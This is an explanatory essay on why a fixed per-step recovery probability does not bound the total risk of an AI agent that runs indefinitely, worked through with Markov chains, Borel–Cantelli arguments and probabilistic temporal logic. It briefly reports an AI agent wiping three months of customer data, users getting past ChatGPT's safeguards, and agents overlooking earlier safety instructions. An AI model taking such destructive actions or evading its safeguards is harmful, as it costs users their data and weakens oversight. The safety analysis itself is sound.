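# Why a fixed chance of recovery at every step does not limit the total risk of an AI system that runs indefinitely

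## What does it mean to be recoverable with probability at least q?

A system is recoverable, in the everyday sense, if someone can return it to an acceptable condition after something goes wrong. Engineers have long wanted this of databases and aircraft, and they now want it of AI agents, which are AI models that act on their own by running commands, editing files or calling other software. No recovery procedure works every time, so a safety requirement has to set a minimum probability, q. For example, it might say that the system must always be recoverable with probability at least 99%. How much protection this gives depends on exactly which event q refers to.

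A company might put an AI agent in charge of its booking service and plan to leave it there for years. The agent would answer customers, update the database, install patches and repair faults. The operators would expect it to make mistakes and want to be able to recover from them.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X in April 2026 that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that much of the internet blamed Crane. Who was at fault hardly matters for recoverability, which depends on whether a usable copy of the data existed somewhere else. A copy would make the deletion a short disruption rather than a permanent loss.

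Whether an action is recoverable depends on its circumstances as well as on the action itself. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility and treats each class as a claim about the available recovery mechanisms, such as backups. Restoring a saved copy can undo an edit to a private file, but in a shared file it may also erase what a colleague wrote in the meantime.

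The operators therefore have to decide which states are acceptable results of a recovery. These are the system's home states, a term that echoes Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, who wanted a learning robot to keep a way back to its "home state". A month-old backup of the booking database may be an exact copy and still lack the last month of bookings. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, similarly argue that a saved state is not always a suitable place for an agent to resume interrupted work, because outdated or unverified progress carries old errors forward. In their tests on file tasks, an agent could restore its files accurately and finish the job, yet have restarted from a point that the rules disallowed.

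The main reason to require only recovery is that guaranteeing nothing ever goes wrong is difficult and can reduce a system's performance. CMU SODA's *Design-Time Computation of the Recoverability of a System*, a project in software verification, starts from the observation that proving a program entirely correct takes a great deal of effort, and that many programs can tolerate a violation if they recover from it. Guaranteeing recovery may be easier than guaranteeing correctness. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) makes a similar case for robots. Most formal methods keep a robot inside a set of safe states, and they reduce performance because they steer it away from the edge of that set. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* instead proposes certifying that the robot can always fall back on a trusted recovery behaviour. Its developers tried this approach on a full-sized racing car in the rain.

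### States, policies and the way home

Calculating a probability of recovery requires a model of how the system moves from one condition to the next. The simplest useful model is a Markov chain, which is a list of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities for the next one. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. Snakes and ladders is a Markov chain because a piece's next position depends only on its current square and the throw of the die. The final square is an absorbing state, meaning that a piece that reaches it never leaves.

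A Markov decision process adds choices. In each state an agent picks an action, and the probabilities for the next state depend on both the state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the process becomes a Markov chain. The booking service has an ordinary policy for normal operation and a recovery policy that takes over after a fault. The recovery policy need not belong to the same agent. It could be a backup program or a procedure that the operators carry out by hand.

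Now the definitions. The recovery probability of a state s, written r(s), is the probability that the system reaches a home state if it starts from s and follows the recovery policy. A home state has recovery probability 1, since the system is already there. For any other state, r(s) is an average of the recovery probabilities of the states that may come next, each weighted by its chance of coming next:

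r(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · r(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step under the recovery policy, and the sum runs over all states s′. If the system cannot get home from a state, that state has the value 0.

A state is recoverable if its recovery probability is at least the threshold q. It is lost if no home state can be reached from it. Moldovan and Abbeel's example is a robot helicopter that has crashed. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for machines that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting them, gives the example of an object that has rolled out of the robot's reach. A lost system may keep changing, as when a ruined database becomes more corrupted, but it can never return to a home state, so one can treat all its later states as a single absorbing state when counting losses.

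Some states are neither recoverable with probability at least q nor lost. If q is 99%, a state with a 60% chance of recovery fails the requirement, even though the system is more likely than not to recover.

r(s) has no deadline, so a recovery that takes a year counts as much as one that takes a minute, unless the operators build a time limit into the model. It also covers only a single recovery and excludes anything that happens afterwards, including the next accident.

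### A place for the requirement in guaranteed-safe AI

The threshold q reflects the view that a safety claim should come with a number and a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, sets out a programme for AI based on this view. It argues that current testing finds faults without showing that none are left. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. The paper also cites bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

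Their argument applies most strongly to systems that run for a long time. A test supports a prediction only while conditions resemble those of the test, and conditions change over the years, partly because people adapt to the system. A self-driving car's record of a million miles without trouble becomes weaker evidence of its safety once other drivers learn that it yields to aggressive driving. Similarly, a month of successful trials is weaker evidence of how a booking agent will behave in its third year.

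Dalrymple and colleagues propose using three components rather than testing alone. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least provides a sound bound. In their formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

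The recoverability requirement fits this framework. The world model supplies the transition probabilities. The specification's value could be the lowest recovery probability among all the states that the system may visit before it is lost, with a permitted range of 0.99 and above. The value could equally be the probability that the system is never lost during the whole run. A regulator could set a 99% threshold for either. The framework does not settle which to use, but the second is closer to its aims, because Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to express what risks a society will accept, for instance as a yearly frequency of accidents of a given size.

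The proposal also includes a trustworthy backup system, which serves as the recovery policy. Operators cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the backup brings the system to a safe state when the main controller fails or the world model turns out to be wrong. The proposal allows deployment with an infinite horizon, but suggests a finite one, after which the system must pass verification again or stop, to make the guarantee more reliable.

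*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), uses both kinds of number. It describes a guardrail that checks each output separately and withholds it if the predicted harm, compared with staying silent, exceeds a threshold. A separate threshold applies to the harm that remains once the guarded system is in use. The paper's safety theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a system that exceeds this second threshold.

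*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, doubts that such proofs are achievable. It argues that the proposal goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use for bridges and buildings. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a related worry, that the world is too complex to model. They argued that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

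The theory of computation also limits what can be checked. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no set of mechanically checkable rules can admit every program that never performs a forbidden action while refusing every program that does. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but it can't establish that a program with no violations so far will never commit one. However, the theorem is about arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. In a model with finitely many states and known probabilities, a computer can calculate the recovery probabilities by solving a finite set of linear equations.

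The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has pursued the idea since mid-2024 under the name Safeguarded AI, with a budget that ARIA's *Funded projects* puts at £59m. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the needed abilities. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18m moved from that work to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now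 puts cybersecurity first among its applications, and it ends in late 2027.

Researchers still want to write requirements that include probabilities. Ammann expects specifications to be written as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over time and with what probability. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. If the tools work, an engineer could write "always recoverable with probability at least 99%" and have a machine check it, so it matters a good deal whether that is the right requirement.

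### Working, Disturbed, Lost

A model with three states is enough to answer this question. It assumes everything the critics doubt a verifier would have: an exact world model and known probabilities that never change. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

The booking service is Working when it runs normally. It is Disturbed when something has gone wrong and a way back still exists, as when the agent has corrupted the database but a good backup survives. It is Lost when the last good copy has gone too. Working is the only home state. At each step, the system moves with these probabilities:

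| State now | Working next | Disturbed next | Lost next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Disturbed | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows a Markov chain with no actions because the agent's ordinary policy and its recovery policy are both fixed. If a step lasts an hour, a disturbance occurs after an average of 100 hours of normal work, or a little over four days. Each disturbance leads to one recovery attempt, which either succeeds or fails and leaves the system permanently lost. The system cannot move from Working to Lost in a single step.

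Set the threshold q at 0.99 and check each state. Working is a home state, so its recovery probability is 1. (Someone might object that this is too generous, and that the system should have to show that it can come back to Working after at least one further step. It can, with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999.) From Disturbed, the system reaches Working with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends up in Lost, where the recovery probability is 0:

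r(Disturbed) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

That meets the threshold exactly. The system can visit only two states before it is lost, Working and Disturbed, and both are recoverable.

Suppose an auditor can compute the recovery probability of the service's current state at any moment. In the first hour it is 1. During a disturbance in the fifth year it is 0.99, provided the service has not already been lost. The service passes every audit before the loss and fails only once it is already Lost. Passing all those earlier audits does not limit the total risk, which is the probability that the service is lost at some time during the whole run.

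## Why does a fixed chance of recovery at every step not limit the total risk?

The 99% threshold applies separately each time the booking service is at risk of being lost, but it does not limit how often that happens. A 1% risk of permanent loss may be tolerable once, but a service exposed to that risk a hundred times is more likely than not to be lost.

To see how the risks combine, we can treat the requirement as a limit on the per-step risk, so that a system that is not yet lost has at most a 1 − q chance of being lost at the next step. When the recovery policy is in charge, this limit follows from r(s) ≥ q, because lost states contribute nothing to r(s). In a home state, the limit is an extra assumption, because a home state has recovery probability 1 by definition, whatever the ordinary policy does next. The booking service stays within the limit, with a per-step risk of 0 in Working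 and 0.01 in Disturbed.

Write pₖ for the per-step risk at step k. To survive n steps, the system has to survive step 1, then survive step 2 given that it survived step 1, and so on:

P(survive n steps) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ) ≥ qⁿ

The inequality holds because each of the n factors is at least q. MIT's lecture notes *Conditioning and Independence* (2018) prove the product rule behind the equation for any finite or infinite sequence of events, if the conditional probabilities exist. The steps need not be independent. The bound still holds if a bad month makes the next month more dangerous, as long as the risk at each step stays at or below 1 − q.

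No argument can get a better guarantee from the same requirement, because some systems are exactly as risky as the bound allows. A system whose per-step risk is always 1 − q meets the requirement at every step, and its chance of surviving n steps is exactly qⁿ. For any q below 1, that chance falls towards zero as n grows. The requirement therefore guarantees only that the total risk of an indefinite run is at most 1, which is true of every system.

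The table shows the guaranteed chance of survival, qⁿ, for three thresholds. The half-life is the number of steps it takes qⁿ to fall to one half.

| Threshold q | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 693 |
| 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.368 | 693,147 |

Each extra nine in the threshold multiplies the half-life by about ten. At one step an hour, a threshold of 0.99 gives a half-life of just under three days. A threshold of 0.999999 gives a half-life of 693,147 steps, or 79 years, which is longer than anyone is likely to run a booking service. But an agent that takes a step every second would take the same number of steps in eight days. We therefore can't judge a threshold without knowing what counts as a step and how many steps the agent will take.

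### How long the booking service lasts

The booking service's chance of surviving n steps is much higher than 0.99ⁿ, because most of its steps carry no risk of loss. Its chance of surviving n recovery attempts is exactly the bound, 0.99ⁿ, because each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99. Each disturbance therefore has a 1% chance of causing the loss of the service, which happens on average at the 100th disturbance.

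To turn this into steps, let W be the average number of steps until loss starting from Working, and D the average starting from Disturbed. In either state the system takes one step and then continues from wherever it lands, and Lost adds nothing further:

W = 1 + 0.99W + 0.01D

D = 1 + 0.99W

The first equation simplifies to W = 100 + D. Substituting the second gives W = 10,100 and D = 10,000. A rougher count also gives W = 10,100. The service works for an average of 100 steps before each disturbance, spends one step on the recovery attempt, and goes through this 101-step cycle an average of 100 times.

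At one step an hour, 10,100 steps is about 14 months. Half of these services are lost within about 7,000 hours, or a little under ten months, which is less than the average because a minority of long runs raises it. Only about 3% are still running at the start of the fifth year. A service that has lasted that long still has an average of 10,100 steps ahead of it whenever it is Working, the same as on the first day.

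The average life of the service depends on how often disturbances occur as well as on the chance of recovering from them. If a disturbance follows a working step with probability d, the same equations give an average life of (1 + 1/d)/(1 − q) steps. With q still at 0.99, making disturbances ten times rarer (d = 0.001) raises the average life to 100,100 steps, or more than 11 years. With d = 0.5, it falls to 300 steps, or 12 and a half days. All three versions of the service have the same recovery probabilities, so an audit of those probabilities alone would not reveal the difference in average life.

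### When the risk changes from step to step

A real service would not face the same odds for ever. Its operators might add backups, or its database might become harder to restore as it grew. The product formula still holds when the risks vary, and letting n grow without limit turns it into the probability of surviving for ever:

P(never lost) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) ⋯

If every pₙ is below 1, this infinite product is positive exactly when the risks are summable, meaning that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ⋯ is finite. Requiring every pₙ to be below 1 excludes the trivial case in which one step is certain to destroy the system, so the other risks make no difference. MIT proves the criterion with logarithms, but a more elementary argument also works.

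Suppose the risks add up to infinity. For any x between 0 and 1, 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, where e is about 2.718. Applying this inequality to the risk at each step and multiplying the results shows that the chance of surviving n steps is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + ⋯ + pₙ). As n increases, the sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls to zero.

Now suppose that the risks have a finite sum. Then from some step N onwards, they add up to less than one half. The chance of being lost at one of those steps is no more than that sum, so a system that reaches step N has a better than even chance of surviving for ever. Its chance of reaching step N is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. So the chance of surviving for ever from the start is positive too.

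It follows that the risk can shrink towards zero and loss can still be certain. Let the risk at step n be 1/(n + 1), so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chances of surviving each step are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., and when they are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4) ⋯ (n/(n + 1)) = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of survival is just under 1% after 100 steps and about one in a million after a million steps, and it approaches zero as the steps continue. Loss is therefore certain eventually, yet the average time to loss is infinite because a few runs last extremely long. This means that a long average lifetime is not evidence that a system might survive for ever.

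If the risk at step n is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the terms cancel to give a (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) chance of surviving the first n steps. This chance is 0.545 after ten steps and 0.505 after a hundred, and it approaches one half. Nearly all the risk comes at the start, so a system that survives the early steps will probably never be lost.

These sequences begin with risks far above 1%, so neither system would meet a 99% threshold at first. Suppose instead that both systems start at n = 99, where the first has a risk of 1/100 and the second has a risk of 1/10,000. Both then meet the threshold at every step, and their risks keep falling. Yet the first has a total risk of 1, while the same cancelling gives the second a total risk of exactly 1%. A regulator who knew only that both systems always met the threshold could not tell which one had the total risk of 1.

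An example from the forum post *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure* is closer to how a company might behave. The chance of surviving each step is 0.9 for ten steps, then 0.99 for a hundred, then 0.999 for a thousand, and so on. A developer might produce this pattern by making each version of an agent ten times safer per step and running it for ten times as many steps. Each version adds exactly 1 to the sum of the risks and has about a 35% to 37% chance of getting through its own period. Only about 5% of systems get through the first three versions. The odds must improve, as the post's title says, but they must also improve fast enough to keep the sum of the risks finite.

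### Why the Borel–Cantelli lemmas do not apply directly

The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas are the standard results linking sums of probabilities to events in an endless sequence. For events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, they relate the sum of the probabilities to whether infinitely many of the events happen.

The first lemma is that if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. The second is that if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

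If Aₙ is the event that the system becomes lost at step n, the second lemma does not give the total risk, for two reasons. First, the events are not independent, because loss is permanent and a system lost at step 5 cannot become lost again at step 6. Second, the probability of Aₙ is not the per-step risk pₙ, because it also includes the chance that the system gets as far as step n. With a constant risk of 1%, the probability of becoming lost exactly at step n is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.01. These probabilities add up to 1, although the per-step risks add up to infinity. For any system, the probabilities of becoming lost at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to at most 1, since at most one of those events can happen.

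The first lemma applies, but it shows only that the system will not become lost infinitely many times, which was already obvious. The operators want to know whether the system will ever become lost.

Letting Aₙ be the event that the system is in a lost state at step n does not solve this problem. That event does repeat, because a lost system stays lost, but the repetitions are not independent, as the second lemma requires. For example, a system with a 1% chance of being lost at step 1 and no risk afterwards has a total risk of 1%. The probability of Aₙ is 1% for every n, so the sum of these probabilities is infinite, and applying the lemma despite the dependence would wrongly make loss certain. MIT uses the same construction, a single event repeated for ever, to show that the second lemma is false without independence.

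### The conditional version

A later version of the result does not require the events to be independent. *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (2013) traces the idea of using conditional probabilities in this way to Paul Lévy's work of 1937. Lévy's version adds up the probability of each event given everything that has happened before it, rather than its probability as seen from the start. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen exactly when this sum is infinite.

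The proof in mathlib's *Generalized Borel-Cantelli lemma* (mathlib is a library of computer-checked mathematics) amounts to keeping a running score. The score goes up by 1 each time an event happens, and at every step it goes down by the probability that the event had just beforehand. The average change at each step is therefore zero, as in a fair bet, which makes the score a martingale. No step changes the score by more than 1, and a martingale with limited steps has probability zero of going to plus or minus infinity. If infinitely many events happened while the probabilities had a finite sum, the score would go to plus infinity. If only finitely many events happened while the probabilities had an infinite sum, it would go to minus infinity. So, with probability 1, the number of events and the sum of the probabilities are either both finite or both infinite.

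In *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, Ying and Degenne (2022) describe writing this proof, and the martingale theory it needs, for the proof checker Lean. The whole project came to about 9,200 lines of code.

To apply Lévy's lemma to permanent loss, let the nth event be that the system becomes permanently lost at step n. This can happen at most once in any run, so only finitely many of these events occur. By the lemma, the conditional risks then have a finite sum in every run, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. Any run that survives for ever while its conditional risks add up to infinity belongs to that set. So if the risks would add up to infinity in every run that survived for ever, the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

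Unlike the product formula, this approach allows the risk at each step to depend on what has happened in the particular run. In the product, pₙ is an average over all the runs that have lasted until step n. An operator watching a single booking service sees no risk for days at a time and then a risk of 0.01 for one hour, and nobody knows in advance which hours those will be. A service that was never lost would, with probability 1, suffer infinitely many disturbances, and each would add 0.01 to the sum of the risks. That sum would be infinite, so the chance that the service lasts forever is zero.

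We can reach much the same conclusion without martingales if we assume a minimum risk at each step. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, a study of AI agents that overlook safety instructions given much earlier, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suppose that the risk at step k is at least some number εₖ, fixed in advance, whatever the system has safely done so far. Each step then multiplies the chance of still being safe by at most 1 − εₖ. If the minimum risks add up to infinity, the chance of staying safe for ever is zero. If the minimum is the same number ε at every step, the probability of a violation within n steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This argument doesn't require the steps to be independent either.

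### Unlimited risk and certain loss

Meeting the threshold at every step puts no limit below 1 on a system's total risk. The bound qⁿ and the system that attains it are enough to prove this. People often confuse this with the claim that a system that always meets the threshold is certain to be lost, which doesn't follow from the threshold.

Requiring 99% recoverability limits the risk at each step to at most 1%, which guarantees a minimum chance of survival. To show that survival is impossible in the long run, we would need to know the minimum risk at each step, and the requirement doesn't set one. A system with no risk meets it, and so does one that takes a 1% risk once and none thereafter.

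A positive risk of a violation at every step does not make failure certain either. Shen and colleagues give the example of independent risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These add up to 1, so by the criterion the system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever, in this case about 29%. Shen and colleagues also point out that a system may enter a region where it can do no harm and which it has no chance of leaving, so every later risk is zero. They therefore present their result as a condition under which failure is certain, and reject the reading that every agent with some randomness in its behaviour must eventually fail.

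In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, falls short. Yampolskiy praises the work but replies that formal proofs can provide 99.9% assurance, and more with more resources, without ever reaching 100%. He moves rather quickly from this to the claim that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will run into a problem anyway.

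That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, and whether a problem is practically certain depends on the risk attached to each. At one in a trillion per decision, the system would fail about three million times on average if it could carry on after each failure, so at least one failure is practically certain. At one in 10²⁰, the system is still less than 100% reliable, but its total risk over the century is about 3%. It also matters what the 99.9% measures. If it is the confidence in a single proof that the system will never make a fatal decision, the total risk is at most 0.1%, however many decisions follow, because doubt about one shared fact does not build up as separate risks do.

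In the same conversation, Yampolskiy also argues that the danger will persist because advanced systems will keep learning and modifying themselves, and because defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. If that keeps the risk above some fixed level, however small, an indefinite run will end in loss. But that the risk will stay above such a level is a prediction about AI systems and the people who attack them, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that no proof reaches 100%.

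## Does the answer depend on how “always recoverable” is written?

"Always recoverable with probability at least 99%" can mean either that the system has at least a 99% chance of recovering at every moment before any permanent loss, or that there is at least a 99% chance that it stays recoverable for the whole run. The second requirement limits the total risk to at most 1%, but a system can meet the first and still be certain to be lost, as the booking service is. Engineers can avoid the ambiguity by writing the requirement in a formal language.

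### Probability and time in one formula

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a language for requirements on systems such as Markov chains. It starts from properties that are true or false of a single run, meaning one infinite sequence of states. PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for a program that checks such formulas, explains the main ones:

- X a ("next") is true if a holds in the next state.
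- F a ("eventually") is true if a holds in at least one state of the run, which may be the present one.
- G a ("always") is true if a holds in every state of the run.

The operator P≥q turns a property of runs into a property of states. The formula P≥q[F home] holds in a state if a run that starts there reaches a home state with probability at least q. For the booking service, where a single Markov chain covers both normal work and recovery, this condition is the earlier definition of a recoverable state. When q is 0.99, the formula holds in Working and Disturbed but not in Lost.

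Since P≥q[F home] is either true or false in each state, it can be nested inside another probability operator, as in P≥p[G P≥q[F home]]. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) treats each formula about states as the set of states where it holds, which makes a nested formula easier to follow. We first find the set of recoverable states, then calculate the probability that a run stays in that set forever and compare it with p. The threshold q applies to what could happen from a single state, while p applies to the run as a whole.

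Often a computer can only estimate the inner probabilities to within some error δ. Tkachev and Abate therefore do the outer calculation twice, once with only the states that certainly meet the inner threshold and once with all the states that might. The true answer lies between the two results. This method can't confirm that the Disturbed state meets a threshold of 0.99, because the state's recovery probability is exactly 0.99 and the estimate has a margin of error.

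The table gives five ways to write the requirement for a single Markov chain. R stands for P≥q[F home], and the arrow means "if ... then". The last column applies the formulas to the booking service with q = 0.99.

| What the requirement covers | Formula | Limit on total risk | Booking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | P≥1[G (R → P≥q[X R])] | None | Passes |
| Each recovery attempt | P≥1[G (Disturbed → R)] | None | Passes |
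| Every state, with certainty | P≥1[G R] | 0 | Fails |
| Every state, with probability p | P≥p[G R] | 1 − p | Fails for every p above 0 |
| Each fixed time | P≥q[F=n R] for every n | 1 − q, if loss is permanent | Fails from hour 103 |

### Requirements that exempt lost systems

Under the per-step formula, a system in a recoverable state must have at least probability q of being in a recoverable state at the next step. A system that stays at home with probability q at each step, and otherwise becomes permanently lost, has exactly that probability while it is at home. Once it is lost, it still meets the requirement, which applies only to systems in a recoverable state. Yet it is certain to be lost eventually, so the formula does not limit the total risk.

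The per-attempt formula doesn't limit the total risk either, since the booking service satisfies it and is still certain to be lost. The formula doesn't limit the number of attempts. If the operators allowed at most ten, and losses could happen only during attempts, the total risk would be at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The formula also doesn't cover losses that happen without an attempt. A service that went straight from Working to Lost would satisfy the formula, since the service would never enter Disturbed.

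Both formulas apply only while the system can still recover, so a loss never counts as a violation once it has happened. Removing the "if" leaves P≥1[G R], which requires every state the system visits to be recoverable and so reduces the total risk to zero.

### Every state, with certainty

Suppose a system meets P≥1[G R] but could reach a lost state. It would get there through a finite sequence of steps, each with a positive probability. The product of those probabilities is positive, so the system would have a positive chance of reaching a state that is not recoverable, which contradicts the requirement. Katoen's lecture series *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2011) proves the general rule that a property holds throughout a run with probability 1 exactly when it holds throughout every possible run.

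In a single Markov chain, the probability that the system stays recoverable forever but never recovers is zero. The proof uses Lévy's zero–one law, which concerns how probabilities change as we observe more of a run.

Lévy's law applies to any event that the whole run determines, such as "the system is at home at some time after step 1,000". The probability of the event, given everything that has happened so far, can change after each step. With probability 1, it approaches 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

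The current probability is always the average of the values it may take after the next step, so the sequence of probabilities is a martingale, like the score in the proof of the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma. It also stays between 0 and 1. If it swung forever between, for example, values below 0.3 and values above 0.6, a gambler could expect to profit from fair bets by buying low and selling high. That is impossible, so the sequence must converge. The full run determines whether the event happens, so the limit is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

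*Martingale Theory for the Average MDP Enjoyer* (Vandenhove, 2025) uses Lévy's law to prove that a system that keeps visiting states with at least a fixed chance of reaching a target will reach it with probability 1. For recoverability, choose any step m and consider the event that the system is at home at step m or later. After each later step, the probability of this event is 1 if it has already happened, and otherwise it is the recovery probability of the current state, which is at least q. Since the probability never falls below q, it can't approach 0, so by Lévy's law it approaches 1 and the event happens. This is true for every m, so the system comes home infinitely often with probability 1.

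Vandenhove recalls proving a version of this result explicitly in 2019, before learning about martingales, and a reviewer calling it a trivial application of martingale theory. A direct proof is fairly short. If the chance of getting home is at least q, then the chance of getting home within some finite time is at least q/2. If the system is still away after that time, its chance of getting home from its new state is also at least q, so we can choose another finite wait and repeat the argument. The chance of staying away through k such waits is at most (1 − q/2)ᵏ, which falls to zero as k grows.

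Both proofs work for any q above 0. If the system has at least a 1% chance of recovery from every state it can visit, then its chance of recovery from each of them is actually 100%. Thresholds of 1%, 99% and 100% therefore accept exactly the same Markov chains.

The size of q matters again if the requirement has a deadline. PRISM allows F≤T, which means "within T steps". If the chance of getting home within T steps is at least q from every state visited, the average wait is at most T/q steps, because each period of T steps has at least a chance q of ending the wait. With a deadline of 24 hours, the average wait is at most a little over 24 hours for q = 0.99 and at most 48 hours for q = 0.5.

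The formula P≥1[G R] gives the strongest possible guarantee against loss, but I doubt many realistic models could satisfy it. A system fails it if there is any possible route to a lost state, however unlikely. For example, the booking service fails it if the model includes a one-in-a-trillion chance that a fire destroys every copy of the database at once.

### Why the same q must apply in every state

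Both proofs use a single positive number q that works in every state. A positive chance of recovery in each state is not enough, because those chances may shrink towards zero as the run continues.

*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018), a later series of the same lectures, gives a random walk as an example. To apply it to the booking service, suppose the agent keeps a backlog of unverified database changes, and home is the state with no backlog. At home, the agent always adds a change. Everywhere else, it adds one with probability 2/3 and clears one with probability 1/3.

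Let r be the chance of ever getting home from a backlog of one. The agent either clears the change at once or adds a second, in which case it has to reduce the backlog by one twice, with chance r each time:

r = 1/3 + (2/3)r²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the right one is 1/2 because the backlog tends to grow and the agent may never clear it. By the same reasoning, the chance of getting home is 1/4 from a backlog of two and 1/8 from a backlog of three, and it halves with each further change.

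No state in this chain is lost, since there is always a way home. But each time the agent leaves home, it has an even chance of never returning. It returns once on average, and with probability 1 it eventually leaves for good. Any fixed threshold would rule this agent out. With q = 0.01, for example, a backlog of seven breaks the requirement, because the chance of getting home is then 1/128, or about 0.8%.

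In *Decisive Markov Chains*, Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007) prove a more general result for systems in which the chance of reaching a target from any state is either zero or at least some fixed positive number. With probability 1, such a system either visits the target infinitely often or enters a state from which it can't reach the target. If the target is home, the system either keeps coming home or becomes lost, and can't drift for ever as the agent with the backlog does. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) describes how algorithms can calculate the chance of reaching the target to any required precision under a weaker condition, that with probability 1 the system reaches either the target or a state from which it can't reach the target.

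Every finite chain satisfies the assumption of Abdulla and colleagues, because a finite collection of positive numbers has a smallest member. This may not help much in practice. If the agent could have a backlog of at most 100 changes, and waited whenever it would have exceeded that limit, it would return home infinitely often with probability 1. But the average time between visits would be about 4 × 10³⁰ steps, so a useful requirement would still need a deadline.

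### Every state, with probability p

Changing the outer probability from 1 to p gives P≥p[G P≥q[F home]], which allows a small chance of failure. Runs that visit a state with recovery probability below q can have a combined probability of at most 1 − p. A lost state has recovery probability 0, so for any q above 0, these include every run that enters a lost state. The total risk is therefore at most 1 − p.

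This limit cannot be lowered, because a system that is lost at the first step with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays at home forever meets the requirement and has a total risk of exactly 1 − p. Lévy's law also applies here to each run separately, and it shows that every run that stays recoverable comes home infinitely often, except for a set of runs with probability zero. The system therefore keeps coming home with probability at least p.

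Raising q does not improve the limit, but it can make the requirement harder to meet. Suppose every run passes once through a state with a recovery probability of 0.98 and faces no further risk if it recovers. The total risk is 2%, and with q = 0.98 the outer probability is 0.98. With q = 0.99, the outer probability drops to zero because every run visits a state below the threshold, even though the total risk is still 2%. Someone who cares only about total risk can leave out the inner operator and write P≥p[G not lost].

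For the booking service, both operating states pass the inner test at q = 0.99. The outer probability is the chance of staying in those two states for ever. Call it w from Working and d from Disturbed:

w = 0.99w + 0.01d

d = 0.99w

The first equation gives w = d. The second then gives w = 0.99w, so w and d are both zero. The nested formula fails even if p is one in a million, but a check of the two operating states finds no problem.

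Katoen's long-run theorem explains the zero without arithmetic. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain ends up in a group of states that it can never leave, and visits all of them infinitely often. The booking service has only one such group, Lost. A finite chain can therefore have a total risk below 1 only if it can reach an invariant set that contains no lost state.

The result is less severe with a time limit, which PRISM allows through G≤n, an "always" that covers only the next n steps. With p and q both at 0.99, the booking service passes for horizons of up to 102 hours and fails beyond that. Over a year, its outer probability is about 42%.

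### Recoverable at each fixed time

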